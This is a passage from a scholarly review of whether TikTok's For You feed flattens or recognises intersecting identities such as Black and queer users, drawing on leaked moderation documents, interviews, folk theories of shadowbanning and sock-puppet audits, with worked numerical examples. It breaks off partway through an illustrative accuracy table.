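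Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reviewed the hidden passages for the broadcaster NPR in *States probed TikTok for years*. In an internal report on the main feed, TikTok had noted "a high volume of … not attractive subjects". Kentucky's investigators found that TikTok then changed its algorithm to show fewer such subjects. In the investigators' view, this promoted "a narrow beauty norm". The complaint also alleges that the algorithm "prioritized beautiful people", as quoted in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

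TikTok's spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. In the statement that Allyn and colleagues printed, he did not specifically deny that TikTok changed the algorithm. TikTok produced the internal report, but the account of what it did in response comes from its opponent in a lawsuit, and the published passages don't explain how the software judged attractiveness.

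If TikTok trained a model on ratings of faces, and the raters tended to prefer light skin, straight hair and thin bodies, the feed would show fewer dark-skinned and fat people even if TikTok had never instructed anyone to suppress them. This would be consistent with what creators told Williams and colleagues, that straight hair and lashes brought them more views. But viewers may have had the same preferences as the raters, in which case the model may have made little difference.

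TikTok has changed parts of its moderation since the first leaks. By March 2020, it had set up moderation centres in California, Dublin and Singapore, and it no longer relies on moderators in China for its international market. Software now does much of the work, and in 2023 it removed more than 100 million videos every quarter. According to the Kentucky documents, software checks each video first, and human moderators see it only if it gets enough views.

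TikTok can still limit a video without removing it. The Kentucky documents describe material that users could find on the app but that TikTok did not recommend, and the current eligibility standards for the For You feed work in the same way. The published documents do not show TikTok applying this treatment to LGBT+ or disabled users after 2019. Outsiders cannot confirm that it has stopped, however, because a creator sees a similar view count whether a video was made ineligible by mistake or did not interest viewers.

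### Respelling "lesbian"

Some creators try to avoid suppression by changing how they describe themselves. For *Algorithmic Bargaining*, Jones (2024) interviewed 12 lesbian creators in the United States and examined 2,159 of their videos about their sexuality. About 9% of the videos contained the spelling "le$bean", mostly as a hashtag. Some participants believed that TikTok restricted the word "lesbian". Their explanations included that TikTok wanted to protect children from unsuitable material and to prevent harassment.

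If TikTok does restrict the word "lesbian", a coarse label could be the cause. Suppose 1,000 videos contain the word and 50 of them (5%) are sexual, compared with 1% of other videos. A filter that looks only at words would correctly associate "lesbian" with sexual content. If it restricted every video with an estimated risk above 3%, it would restrict all 1,000, including 950 non-sexual videos about subjects such as dating, coming out or pets.

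The creator of the cat video would experience this as suppression of lesbians, but it happens because the filter cannot distinguish between videos that use the word. A filter that also examined the pictures could let most of the 950 through. The spelling "Le$bean" gets past the simple filter while the filter has no data on it. If people who post sexual videos also adopt the spelling, the filter will learn to block it.

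Course notes and press reports from 2021 describe a similar problem with race. The creator Ziggi Tyler complained about a TikTok tool for detecting hate speech, and Reagle notes that "black lives matter" prompted a warning while "white supremacy" did not. This software also seems to have misclassified a group's description of itself as abuse of the group, though that doesn't explain why "white supremacy" did not trigger a warning.

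Jones did not test whether "lesbian" reduces a video's reach, and her participants disagreed about it. One believed that #lesbian brought her less engagement. Others thought shadowbanning did not exist and that people used it to explain videos that had simply done badly. Some respelled the word because the respelling was funny, fashionable and a sign of belonging. Most of the videos did not use the respelling, but this is weak evidence that the ordinary word was safe, because Jones could not include videos that TikTok had already removed.

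Fear of suppression can make people present simplified versions of themselves. One participant thought she avoided trouble because she was "playing a caricature of some facet of this culture" and never discussed anything serious. Another disliked the term "le$bean", which she thought did not help the community, but used it because making videos was her business and she had bills to pay. Jones calls this "algorithmic bargaining", in which creators change their work to get a particular result from the algorithm.

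Other participants, by contrast, believed that TikTok rewarded a consistent niche, so they would get more views if it classified them as lesbian creators rather than as creators who happened to be lesbian. This seems to conflict with the belief that TikTok suppresses lesbian content, but they could both be true if a filter penalised the word "lesbian" while the recommender used other signals to match the videos to viewers who wanted them. One participant felt that the algorithm protected her because it sent her videos to people who wouldn't comment "ew, lesbians".

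A recommender system that recognises a user's identity can also reveal it to others. Several of Jones's participants worried that TikTok would show their videos to relatives, acquaintances or employers who did not know they were lesbians. Some of Simpson and Semaan's interviewees also complained of being "outed" by the algorithm.

### Hiding a group requires finding it

Flattening occurs when a system fails to distinguish a subgroup from the broader group, whereas targeted suppression requires that distinction. A feed flattens the Black student who saw mostly white gay TikTok if it fails to tell her apart from other gay viewers. To suppress Black gay creators in particular, TikTok would have to tell their videos apart from those of other gay creators. Without that distinction, it could still suppress all gay videos or all Black creators, but it couldn't single out Black gay creators.

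The leaked rules show how a platform can single out specific groups and still treat their members as all alike. Moderators first had to identify autistic people and people with Down syndrome, whom broad categories such as "comedy" or "Germany" would not have picked out. TikTok then treated everyone they found as equally fragile. The German activist Raul Krauthausen objected to this, telling Köver and Reuter that disabled people "are not all the same" and that some cope with abuse better than others. Because moderators identified these users by eye, the recommender did not need to, so a platform can single out people by an identity that its recommender does not detect.

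Suppression can also occur without anyone choosing a target. Ungless and colleagues note that a recommender may learn to show fewer LGBTQ+ videos because they resemble earlier videos that drew many negative reactions. The extent of the suppression depends on how well the system distinguishes between viewers.

Suppose that 1,000 people might see a lesbian creator's video and that each has a 50% chance of finishing it. Fifty of them are hostile, and each of those has a 20% chance of reporting it. A finish adds 1 to the score and a report subtracts 50. A system that uses one average for everybody expects a report from 1% of viewers, so the video's score is

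$$0.5\times1-0.01\times50=0$$

and it reaches almost nobody. A system that recognises the hostile viewers gives the video a score of −9.5 for them and 0.5 for the other 950. It can then show the video to the people who will enjoy it and keep it from the rest, which is what Jones's participant thought was happening to her. In this example the suppression results from flattening, but the system has flattened the audience and not the creator.

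A beauty creator told Williams and colleagues that TikTok had flagged her dance videos as inappropriate, although she was fully dressed and dancing as people do in her Caribbean culture. She pointed out that videos of people "near twerking" went viral. A filter that did not distinguish Caribbean dancing from sexual display could explain the flags, but it should have flagged the other dancers too. It therefore seems more likely that TikTok, or viewers who reported her, treated her differently because she is Black.

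However, she could see only the twerking videos that had not been blocked. If a filter wrongly blocked one dance video in five at random, regardless of who made it, the other four could still go viral, and every creator who lost a video would see plenty of similar ones in her feed. To test which explanation is right, researchers could ask dancers of different ethnicities to perform the same routine in the same clothes and upload it from similar accounts. Equal rates of flagging would point to a crude filter, and a higher rate for the Black dancers would point to unequal treatment by the software or by viewers.

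If TikTok merged everyone into "LGBT" and then suppressed that category, the survey's bisexual and gay respondents who posted similar things should have lost similar numbers of videos. The gap between 22% and under 5% suggests that something distinguished the two groups, perhaps what they posted about or the viewers who reported them. If the gap is real, a single broad category can't explain it, but the numbers are too small to exclude chance.

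Suppression could also explain the Black student's feed, which looks like a plain case of flattening, if reports and filters had stopped many Black gay creators' videos early. Viewing data for the existing videos could distinguish between the two explanations. If Black gay videos reach large audiences but not her, the recommender has inferred her interests incorrectly. If most people who see them watch to the end, but TikTok still shows them to hardly anyone, something is suppressing them.

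## The opposing case: feeds that recognise users in detail

Unlike the Black student, many TikTok users find the feed so specific that they feel recognised. Ellen Simpson, whose interviews included the student's complaint, told the University of Colorado Boulder that many people on the app were having an "Oh, I'm seeing me" moment.

A recommender optimised only for engagement can benefit from serving small groups. Suppose that 200 people in a million each have a 60% chance of finishing a video about two women who run a farm together, and everyone else has a 1% chance. All of them have a 20% chance of finishing a comedy clip. A television channel, which must show all its viewers the same thing, would pick the comedy and get 200,000 finishes instead of about 10,000. A feed can show the farm video to the 200 and the comedy to the rest, which adds about 80 finishes. The gain is tiny, but the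 system can repeat it for every small group it finds, and no editor has to think of the group first.

Communities about this specific do exist on TikTok. Lutz and Aragon cite one study of queer farming there and others on the hashtags neurodivergent people use to tell their stories. Although they proposed the idea of compression, they accept part of the opposing case, since they set out to study how the feed both forms spaces for Latinx identity and compresses it.

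### The algorithmic crystal

In *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) give the most developed account of a feed that recognises people in detail. Between February and May 2021 they interviewed 24 active TikTok users, all of them students at two community colleges and a private university in California, who took part for course credit. They asked how the students used the app, what they saw on it and what the algorithm would be like if it were a person.

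Most of the students, particularly the heavy users, believed the algorithm learned who they were from their behaviour. One said it was showing her "everything from the corners of my mind". Another listed education, pets, theatre and horse videos among her interests, and liked how they all blended into one page. She trusted that frog videos would return even when she hadn't seen one for a while. Instagram, by contrast, was still showing her Disney videos from a phase she had left behind, so she was using it less.

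Lee and colleagues compare the feed to a crystal that reflects the many facets of a user's changing self. The user can polish the crystal. She may do this without trying, by watching what she enjoys, or deliberately, by liking some videos and rejecting others. One white student noticed that her feed showed mostly white people, and during the Black Lives Matter protests she began liking videos by Black creators to change it.

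The comparison also covers how users see other people. In "refraction", a user looks at a stranger and sees mainly what they have in common, such as a love of mystery books. In "diffraction", the feed splits the user into parts, as a prism splits white light, and connects each part with a different group. She might feel she belongs among bakers, fantasy readers and people who share her politics, though these groups have nothing else in common and she never speaks to any of them.

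Some of the students' comments suggest that the feed went well beyond popular material. One said that many videos have few views once you get deep enough into a "side" of TikTok, the users' term for a subculture. Lee and colleagues also mention that in late 2021 thousands of users thought their feeds had broken because the videos had become more mainstream than usual. People would hardly have noticed this change if their feeds had already been generic.

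It is harder to say how much of this the software caused. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* confirms with controlled accounts that the feed responds both to deliberate signals and to passive ones such as viewing time. But its tests also suggest that users may have trouble getting rid of unwanted videos, so it seems easier to add a facet of one's identity to the feed than to remove one. The most effective deliberate signal was "Not interested", which is hard to find in TikTok's interface.

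Users may also overestimate how well the feed fits them. If someone watches 200 videos a day and 1% of them happen to fit her life uncannily well, she sees two such videos every day, and she may remember them much better than the other 198. The study accepted only active users, so it excluded anyone who had given up on TikTok because its recommendations didn't fit them.

Three of the five researchers on *Not Just 'For You'* (Cullen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had worked on the original study. The paper applies the crystal to communication and to "identity work", the effort people put into forming and expressing who they are. This moves the idea away from a user alone with her reflection. *The Role of TikTok Sharing Practices* (2024), a study of how people share videos from their feeds, describes the crystal's picture of the self as "multifaceted, yet also partial".

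### One facet at a time

A feed can reflect many facets of a person and still miss how they combine. Lee and colleagues write that a person can rotate a crystal to reveal one facet at a time, and that their participants similarly saw one video at a time and recognised which side of themselves it belonged to. A user with six facets has 15 possible pairs. Her feed could cover all six facets without showing a video that combines any two, and she could still truthfully call it varied, accurate and personal. A system that stores a separate vector for each interest could easily produce such a feed.

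If the Black student's feed had shown her gay videos, Black comedy and something about her college course, it would have been many-sided and might have passed the students' test. But she was looking for videos that were both Black and gay. Most of the students' examples were hobbies, and someone who likes theatre and horses doesn't usually feel overlooked when no video features both.

One of the interviews does describe a combination of identities. A Mexican woman who had found Spanish very hard to learn said that TikTok put her among the "no sabo kids", young Latinos who don't speak Spanish well. The name comes from a learner's mistake for "no sé" ("I don't know"). She liked seeing a community of people who loved everything about being Mexican but couldn't speak Spanish. A system that treated "Mexican" and "English-speaking" as separate facts about her would have had no particular reason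 to show her these videos.

The woman in Philadelphia whom Lutz and Aragon interviewed belonged to much the same group, yet her feed contained fast Spanish that she couldn't follow. The difference may be due to luck or to what each woman had watched. But the "no sabo" videos had also become a trend with its own name. A shared name gives creators a hashtag and viewers a search term, and the resulting engagement gives a recommender a pattern to learn. A bisexual Zapotec speaker in Chicago has no such label to search for, and probably few videos about people like them to watch to the end.

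Lee and colleagues also found that participants saw themselves as complex but often had a one-dimensional view of other people who shared a trait with them. One described creators as vessels for content that could have "anybody's face". If viewers care about a single shared trait, a creator has little reason to show them any others. A feed could therefore recognise its viewers in detail and still encourage its creators to present only one part of themselves.

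### "TikTok knew I was queer before I did"

The most striking evidence for the opposing case comes from people who say their feed recognised their sexuality or gender before they did. A form that asks about sexuality could not do this, because it records only what people already believe about themselves.

For *Clocked by the App*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Argyle (2024) interviewed five TikTok users in Canada who had discovered part of a queer identity on the platform. "Clocked" is slang for being found out. Argyle's interest began with the YouTuber Alayna Joy, who had called off her engagement to a man and credited TikTok with showing her she was a lesbian. Argyle had also met someone who had thought they were pansexual before realising they were asexual, and someone who had thought they were cisgender before realising they were non-binary.

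These changes are finer than the difference between straight and queer. Joy had already considered herself bisexual, so she would have learned nothing new from a feed that recognised only "LGBT". The interviews also suggest that some people welcome being recognised. Argyle took a section title from the remark that it is "refreshing to be understood, even if it's by a big bad computer".

Viewing time may explain how this happens. A woman who would describe herself as straight in a survey may finish videos of two women dating, then open the comments. She can do this without telling anyone or even noticing the habit. Users interviewed for *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms* felt they were "sharing a secret with the algorithm" through their clicks and searches. The system can respond without a concept of lesbianism because it only has to predict that she will finish the next such video.

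Even so, Argyle thinks it is more accurate to say that TikTok guessed than that it knew. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 users who think they are straight will later identify as queer. The feed shows many queer videos to 80% of these 50 and to 10% of the other 950. The guess is then right for 40 people and wrong for 95, so only about 30% of the users shown many queer videos will later identify as queer. The 40 have a remarkable story to tell, so their cases are more likely to be reported than those of the 95, most of whom scroll on and forget the videos.

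People like the 95 do exist. In an essay for Xtra Magazine, the digital-culture scholar Jon Heggestad, who is queer, describes getting transphobic videos while a straight friend's feed was "dripping with queer content". Real Life's *Mirror of Your Mind* reports that Twitter users were bemused by TikTok's mistakes about them, and that a surprising video can make people ask why TikTok thinks they are bisexual, a parent of two or an alcoholic. Argyle recruited only people who had made a discovery, so the thesis can show what the experience is like but not how often the feed is right.

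### Who does the discovering?

*Coming Out through Algorithms*, a longer article by Heggestad, objects to the phrase on different grounds. It begins with a short song about coming out as bisexual that the singer Sarah Barrios posted in 2021. At the end of the song, she says that TikTok made her gay. Most of the more than 5,000 comments agreed with her, though some objected that this isn't how it works. Her lyrics support the objectors, because a few lines earlier she sings that she had always known she wasn't straight.

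Heggestad argues that such phrases make the algorithm the subject of the sentence and the person its object, whereas in older accounts of coming out the person acts and speaks. But Heggestad doesn't think people ever came out entirely alone. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, Heggestad notes that medicine, law and religion pressed people in the nineteenth century to confess to deviant desires, and that gay people later used the same vocabulary to demand recognition. Heggestad therefore treats coming out as the work of an "assemblage", a network of people, technologies and institutions that all affect the result.

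The phrase leaves out the part people play, as an essay by Olivia B., cited by Argyle, shows. She realised she was a lesbian after finding lesbian TikTok and, through it, the "Lesbian Masterdoc", a Google document with questions to help women tell real attraction to men from attraction they feel only because society expects it. Somebody wrote the document, and other people made the videos that spread it in 2021. Viewers' engagement then led the recommender to show it to more people, and Olivia B. had to answer the questions honestly. Much of the insight came from the people who wrote and discussed the document, although the recommender delivered it.

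This makes a successful discovery weaker evidence that the feed had a detailed model of the user. The feed might have had only a rough profile of Olivia B., perhaps that she finished videos by women about relationships. A rough match would have been enough to bring her a very precise set of questions, which she then worked through herself. Heggestad also has a political reason for caution, since the claim that an app can make people gay would give a ready argument to conservatives who accuse the media of "grooming" children.

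### Strangers who feel the same

Recognition can also matter to people who already know they are queer. In *TikTok's queer public culture of mental health support*, Byron analysed an Australian survey of 660 LGBTQ+ people aged 16 to 25. Of these, 378 had found support for their mental health on social media, including 274 on Instagram and 195 on TikTok. The support on Instagram came mostly from private conversations with close friends, while on TikTok it came mostly from strangers, often without any direct contact.

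Seventy-five people named TikTok as their most supportive platform, and 66 explained why. Of those 66, 22 mentioned people sharing their experiences and 21 mentioned finding "people like me" or something similar. One respondent valued strangers who "can explain how I feel when I could not do that myself". Some preferred TikTok because they could relate to people there without any pressure to reply.

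These answers are good evidence that the feed showed some young people videos that broad categories might have missed, such as those about being queer and depressed. But "people like me" could refer to a shared sexuality, a shared diagnosis or both, and Byron notes that it is often unclear which kind of struggle respondents mean. Byron also omits demographic details from the quotations to focus on what the respondents had in common, so we can't tell whether a Black respondent found other Black queer people or white queer people whose depression resembled hers.

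For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) ran seven design workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, most of whom were not heterosexual. Participants struggled to connect what they did on social media with what the feed then showed them and how it made them feel, a breakdown the researchers call "entanglement". When asked to design a better platform, they wanted ways to add context to their engagement.

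A hypothetical case shows why they might want this. One viewer watches a video about panic attacks to the end because it comforts her, and another because it frightens her and she can't look away. If the system records only viewing time, it has the same evidence about both. That evidence may identify exactly the right subject without showing whether either viewer wants more of it.

### Does lesbian TikTok include all lesbians?

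A feed that leads a user to lesbian TikTok may not lead them to its Black, disabled or older members. The evidence for detailed recognition comes mostly from young people, few of whom belonged to these smaller groups. Lee and colleagues' participants included one Black student and only three who identified as queer, bisexual or pansexual, and they acknowledge that their sample did not adequately represent LGBTQ+ people. Their oldest participant was 43, and Byron's survey included no one over 25, so none of these studies could show whether a lesbian of 60 finds women her age on TikTok. Parfaite also points out in *'Filtered Out' but Not Forgotten* (2024) that researchers studying algorithms and identity have given too little attention to Black users.

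The white student who wanted to see more Black creators believed she could change her feed by liking their videos. If the system can learn that preference from her, it can presumably learn it from the Black student too. But the white student could start with any of a huge number of Black creators, while the Black student would first need to come across some Black gay videos to like. Lee and colleagues, citing Karizat and colleagues, say that TikTok at first shows new users white, straight and conventionally attractive young people. Users who differ from this default have to do most of the work of correcting it.

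A system that correctly identifies every lesbian viewer may still rarely show them disabled lesbians. Suppose that 5% of lesbian videos feature a disabled woman and that a new viewer sees 20 lesbian videos picked at random. The chance that none of them features a disabled woman is 36% ($0.95^{20}\approx0.36$). If popularity bias halves these videos' share of what the system shows, that chance rises to 60%. A disabled newcomer who sees none of these videos may think that there is nobody like her.

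### Learning how to be queer

Newcomers also learn from the feed what queer people are like. Argyle draws on Duguay's idea of the "lesbian digital dreamgirl", an ideal of the online lesbian as white, non-disabled and feminine. If the most popular lesbian creators fit this ideal, a feed could guess a newcomer's sexuality correctly and then show her only one way to express it.

A shared style can be useful. Argyle also cites Lin's work on how lesbian ways of dressing help to create safe spaces on TikTok. Someone who has just realised that she is a lesbian may be grateful for clothes that other lesbians will recognise. But the style becomes a burden when she thinks she has to dress that way to count as a lesbian.

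The crystal is a poor guide here because it implies that the user's identity exists before the feed reflects it. For example, a new user might have been equally happy in a masculine or a feminine style, but 18 of the first 20 lesbian videos she sees feature feminine women. She finishes most of them because they are about being a lesbian. The system records this as a preference for feminine lesbians, and after a month of such videos she has that preference. A researcher who then compared her feed with her stated tastes would find an excellent match. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that information from an algorithm may change how people see themselves, so the feed could have partly created the match.

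Some of the discovery stories are evidence against this worry. A feed that showed only the most popular way to be queer would be unlikely to lead anyone to stop identifying as pansexual and start identifying as asexual, or to move from cisgender to non-binary. For at least some people, TikTok widened the range of identities they could consider. But those stories concern sexuality and gender, and a newcomer could learn many new words for both from creators who are almost all white and non-disabled.

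### What happens to the four premises

The objection is compatible with the first premise, that the feed works from limited signals. Nobody who praises the feed denies this, and the students attributed its accuracy to what they had watched, liked and skipped. Their experience shows how much a system can infer from such signals.

The second premise is false as a general claim. The woman among the "no sabo kids" belonged to a specific combination of identities, and by her account the feed showed her videos that matched it. Her case, together with the way recommenders work, supports the narrower claim that signals are likely to miss an intersection when it has few videos, no common name and few members who have found one another. The third premise needs the same restriction. It is false of some feeds, but the Black student's feed still lacked Black gay TikTok.

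The opposing case leaves the fourth premise, that a feed showing the broad version of an identity harms users, largely intact. The benefits of precise feeds don't count against it, because the premise is about broad ones. Precise feeds also carry a risk, since they can out a user to a relative who glances at her phone. The experiences of Byron's respondents would seriously challenge the premise if many of them had drawn comfort from feeds that showed only the most general version of queer life. To find out, researchers would have to ask them whom they meant by "people like me".

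## What audits and fairness tests can show

The third premise, that the loss reaches the feed, fits the Black student's account but not everyone's. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from interviews, which record what people experienced and believed but not what caused it. The student couldn't see what TikTok showed a white lesbian with the same habits, so she couldn't tell whether the system had treated her differently, let alone why it ranked the videos that way.

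A folk theory is evidence about the cause only if people would be less likely to believe it if it were false. Suppose 60% of creators would suspect suppression if TikTok were suppressing them, and 40% would suspect it even if TikTok were not, because everyone has videos that do badly. One creator's suspicion then raises the odds of suppression by a factor of only 1.5. Ten suspicious creators who all watched the same video about shadowbanning provide little more evidence than one.

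Folk theories are more useful as hypotheses to test. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, describe how earlier researchers collected creators' beliefs about what gets a video recommended and tested them against data. Creators mentioned engagement, posting time and piling up hashtags, and the researchers confirmed the first two.

### Black users who test the feed themselves

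Some users try to do this testing themselves. For the first paper in her dissertation, Parfaite analysed 138 TikTok videos, posted between December 2020 and April 2024, in which Black creators discussed the For You algorithm. She calls users "tactical" if they try to steer their feeds, "experimental" if they run tests to expose bias, and "critical" if they mostly watch the feed warily and try not to absorb its prejudices.

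One tactical user said she followed over 2,500 people, all of them Black, and that liking a single video by a white creator could still fill her whole feed with white creators. Other users said they had to deliberately like and skip videos for three to ten days to get more Black creators in their feeds. Many users were pleased with the result, and Parfaite found that they described the algorithm's bias towards their identity as good when it brought them videos they recognised themselves in.

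One user experimented with a filter that lightened her skin and reported that the filtered videos went viral. This suggests that the ranking favors lighter skin, but she may have put more work into the videos she planned to filter, or viewers, not the ranking, may have favored lighter skin. It would have been a stronger test if she had made twenty videos first and then tossed a coin to decide which ones got the filter. That would have kept her effort from biasing the result, but it still wouldn't have separated the effect of the ranking from viewers' preferences.

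A creator called Toxic Chef organised a larger experiment, in which Black women liked, shared and commented on one another's videos to "break" the algorithm. Her post got more views than any other in her roughly five years on social media. Later posts got fewer views even though people kept engaging with them, and she wondered whether TikTok was suppressing her. But a burst of comments would probably help any creator, and posts that follow a record usually get fewer views. A comparison group of white creators doing the same thing at the same time would have shown whether the Black women benefited less.

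For her second paper, Parfaite surveyed 445 Black TikTok users in the United States. They rated how central being Black was to their self-image and how far they agreed with statements about the For You page (FYP). Some statements described the algorithm as responsive ("The FYP algorithm understands me") and others as insensitive ("The FYP algorithm dismisses my interests").

Parfaite found that people whose racial identity was more central to them rated the algorithm as both more responsive and more insensitive. A one standard deviation increase in centrality was associated with about 1.4 more points for responsiveness and 1.5 more for insensitivity, on scales with a range of about 30 points. Her third paper combines this result with the videos and proposes the term "algorithmic dissonance" for the conflicting feelings of people who enjoy a feed they also consider biased.

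The survey may not support this conclusion. The dissertation's appendix marks the insensitivity statements as reverse-coded, which would mean that a high score shows disagreement with them. People with a more central racial identity would then simply be happier with the feed on both scales. The main text interprets high scores the other way, but several of its results make more sense if the scale was reversed:

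- Parfaite adds the two scores together to measure overall responsiveness, which works only if a high score is favourable on both.
- Respondents with more ethical concerns about the algorithm had lower insensitivity scores, which surprised her. If the scale was reversed, they found the feed more insensitive, as one would expect.
- Earlier research had found that people who knew more about how algorithms work considered them slightly less insensitive. Parfaite's results seem to contradict this for two kinds of knowledge, but they agree with it if the scale was reversed.

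The videos still show that many Black users have mixed feelings about TikTok. Under either reading, the survey's regression model explains little of the variation in overall responsiveness scores (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.05, rising to 0.13 when Parfaite separated four kinds of awareness of algorithms). The survey also measures opinions of the feed rather than its content, so two people could give the same feed very different scores.

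### One account, recorded for four hours

For *S'imaginer Queer TikTok*, a master's thesis from Quebec, Arseneault (2025) recorded a TikTok feed as it developed. Arseneault, a young queer man in Montreal, opened a new account and looked for queer videos using only the For You feed. He watched, liked and rejected videos according to his own tastes. Over 11 sessions totalling almost four and a half hours, he saw 593 videos.

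At first, the feed showed Canadian scenery, hockey, travel and cats, with very few racialised, disabled or queer people. When TikTok offered him a box for customising the feed, he entered "gay", "queer", "lgbt" and three similar terms. Each time, TikTok displayed a message that it couldn't process his preference. Queer videos began to appear in quick succession only in the fourth session, after more than two hours of use.

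Arseneault liked a video by a Black man whose voice sounded gay to him, and then saw more videos with Black people in them but none about LGBT life. He noted that the algorithm had detected that the man was Black but not that he was gay. The third premise predicts this, but it followed a single like, and he had no second account to show what the feed would have contained without it. He also acknowledges that he was guessing the man's sexuality from a stereotype, so the man may not have been gay.

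Arseneault also interviewed 11 queer TikTok users in Montreal, aged 18 to 24, by video call. They had the app open and showed him videos from their feeds, so the interviews relied less on memory than ordinary ones, although the participants chose what to show. Henri, who is Black and non-binary, described Black Queer TikTok as their community and "really a safe space". Rivière, who is white, described seeing videos about the same feminist issue from a woman, then a queer woman, a racialised woman and a queer racialised woman.

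Henri had found almost exactly what the American student was looking for. Researchers interviewed her in 2020 and Henri in 2024, and there may have been more Black queer videos by then. The two may also have used the app differently. Most of Arseneault's interviewees were white, and he acknowledges that white people were overrepresented. His interviews therefore show that a feed can serve this intersection, but not how often it does.

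### Controlled accounts

To find out what causes feeds to differ, researchers run two sock-puppet accounts at the same time, from the same country and with the same settings, but have only one of them take a particular action, such as liking certain videos. If the two feeds then differ more than those of two accounts that behave identically, the action probably caused the extra difference.

Audits need a comparison with identical accounts because feeds vary a lot by chance. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of TikTok accounts that only scrolled, and between 66% and 70% of the videos in their feeds differed. A Black user and a white user who compared feeds would therefore see mostly different videos even if TikTok treated them the same way.

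Of the actions Boeker and Urman tested, following a creator changed the feed most. The paper's summary and results section are inconsistent about whether liking a video or watching it for longer came second. They gave their accounts popular interests, such as football, food, films and cats. When an account's interests were only a few very common hashtags, its feed did not diverge much from its twin's, and they recommended further tests with niche hashtags. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether TikTok can recognise a small group.

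Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated these tests in January and February 2025 and found a different order of influence, with watching ahead of following. TikTok may have changed, but they also found a problem with the method. When they requested the accounts' data under European privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Boeker and Urman had also used the website, but nobody knows whether it had this fault in 2021.

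The choice of measure can also change the result. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries by the proportion of hashtags their videos shared, American accounts were 25% to 38% similar to one another, and accounts elsewhere were mostly about a tenth as similar. When they instead counted any two videos with one matching hashtag as similar, the figures rose to 80% to 90% for the American accounts and about 65% for most of the others, so location seemed to matter much less. A study of identity would face the same problem if it counted any two videos with #gay as a match.

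TikTok also shows users many videos that it has not chosen to suit them. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou, 2024) presents a method for separating videos that exploit a user's known interests from those that explore new ones, and applies it to the histories of real users. Mosnar and colleagues report that the study found only about 30% to 50% of videos were personalised. If half the videos in a Black lesbian's feed are there to test new interests, those videos are weak evidence of how well the system has inferred her interests. Researchers should look at how the feed changes after she reacts to them.

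*When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* offers a better way to audit TikTok. Its researchers automated the mobile app and learned to copy an account by sending TikTok the same viewing history from a new one. TikTok treated the copies indistinguishably from the original. Researchers can therefore give several accounts the same history, then have each behave differently.

They used this method to study interests in cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account saw 200 videos while it showed interest in a topic and 200 more while it rejected the topic. Some accounts then started watching the topic again, and many of their feeds filled up with it once more. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. The result makes the complaint of the user with 2,500 Black creators more plausible, since an interest suppressed for days can return when the user engages with it again, though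 it doesn't show that one like is enough.

### Tests that come close to identity

Some audits have varied who the user appears to be. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an earlier test of TikTok's app that compared accounts by age and gender, and Mosnar and colleagues report that age had the most influence on both videos and advertisements. Other audits, including *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), used accounts trained to seem politically left-leaning or right-leaning. But nobody appears to have published an audit of TikTok that varies race and sexuality together.

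*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which concerns YouTube. It began with a folk theory among parents in Kyrgyzstan, who feared that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The researchers used controlled accounts to search and browse as a child might, and research assistants from a university in the capital, Bishkek, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos.

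The parents were right that YouTube favoured videos in Russian. It did so even when equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms were used, and more strongly for subjects that interest children. Accounts that watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to get fewer recommendations in Kyrgyz than new accounts that had watched nothing. The results were similar in Bishkek, where many people speak Russian, and in a village where few do.

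A preference for Kyrgyz cartoons combines an interest in cartoons with a language. YouTube's recommender may have responded to the interest but not the language, because most viewers of similar cartoons watch them in Russian. Or there may be too few Kyrgyz cartoons to fill a feed, although UNICEF, a state television channel and a popular children's brand all post videos for children in Kyrgyz. In either case, these accounts had signalled the preference clearly and were shown less of what matched it. This is the best experimental support for the third premise, but it comes from another platform and concerns language, which software can detect more easily than sexuality or race.

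The same project shows why such tests need local knowledge. When Escher and colleagues repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected to look for French, the colonial language, but YouTube most often recommended recitations from the Quran. They could not interpret this result without knowing what Algerians were worried about.

No published audit appears to have tested whether TikTok's change of ownership in the United States and the planned retraining on American data affected how well its feed recognises American minorities. Comparing old and new feeds is not enough, because content also changes, and Mosnar and colleagues warn that this can make even audits a few days apart differ. Anyone who recorded the feeds of matched American and Canadian accounts before the deal could record them again now. A larger change in the American feeds would suggest that the retraining was the cause.

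### Viewing histories from real users

Controlled accounts behave artificially. They may watch every matching video to the end and skip all the others, which no person does. Researchers can instead ask users to request their own viewing histories from TikTok and donate them. *AutoLike* mentions a project that collected data from 347 people this way. The histories show what real users saw, but researchers cannot change one factor while holding the others constant.

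Small groups are a problem here too. If 10% of 347 donors were Black and 15% were LGBT, and the two were unrelated, about five donors would be both. Researchers would have to recruit Black LGBT users specifically and ask them about their identity, because viewing histories don't record it. They could then compare each donor with a white LGBT user who had watched similar videos in the first week, and see whether the two feeds became equally specific.

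### Comparing accuracy between groups

A company can also test a recommender without showing anyone new videos. Engineers hide part of each user's history, train the system on the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden part. They usually report one average for all users, but they can also calculate a separate average for each group.

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues compared the accuracy of film and music recommendations across demographic groups in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018). Accuracy differed between age groups and between men and women, and the largest group did not always get the most accurate recommendations. In *Support the Underground* (2021), Kowald, Muellner and colleagues divided listeners with unusual tastes in music into four groups. Recommendations were more accurate for groups whose members also listened to the other groups' music, a difference that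 a single category of "niche listeners" would have hidden.

Averages for one identity at a time can completely hide how a system performs for people who share a combination of identities. In the invented example below, a prediction counts as correct if the system's ten suggestions include the next video that the user finished.

| Group | Users | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not LGBT | 800 | 400 | 50% |
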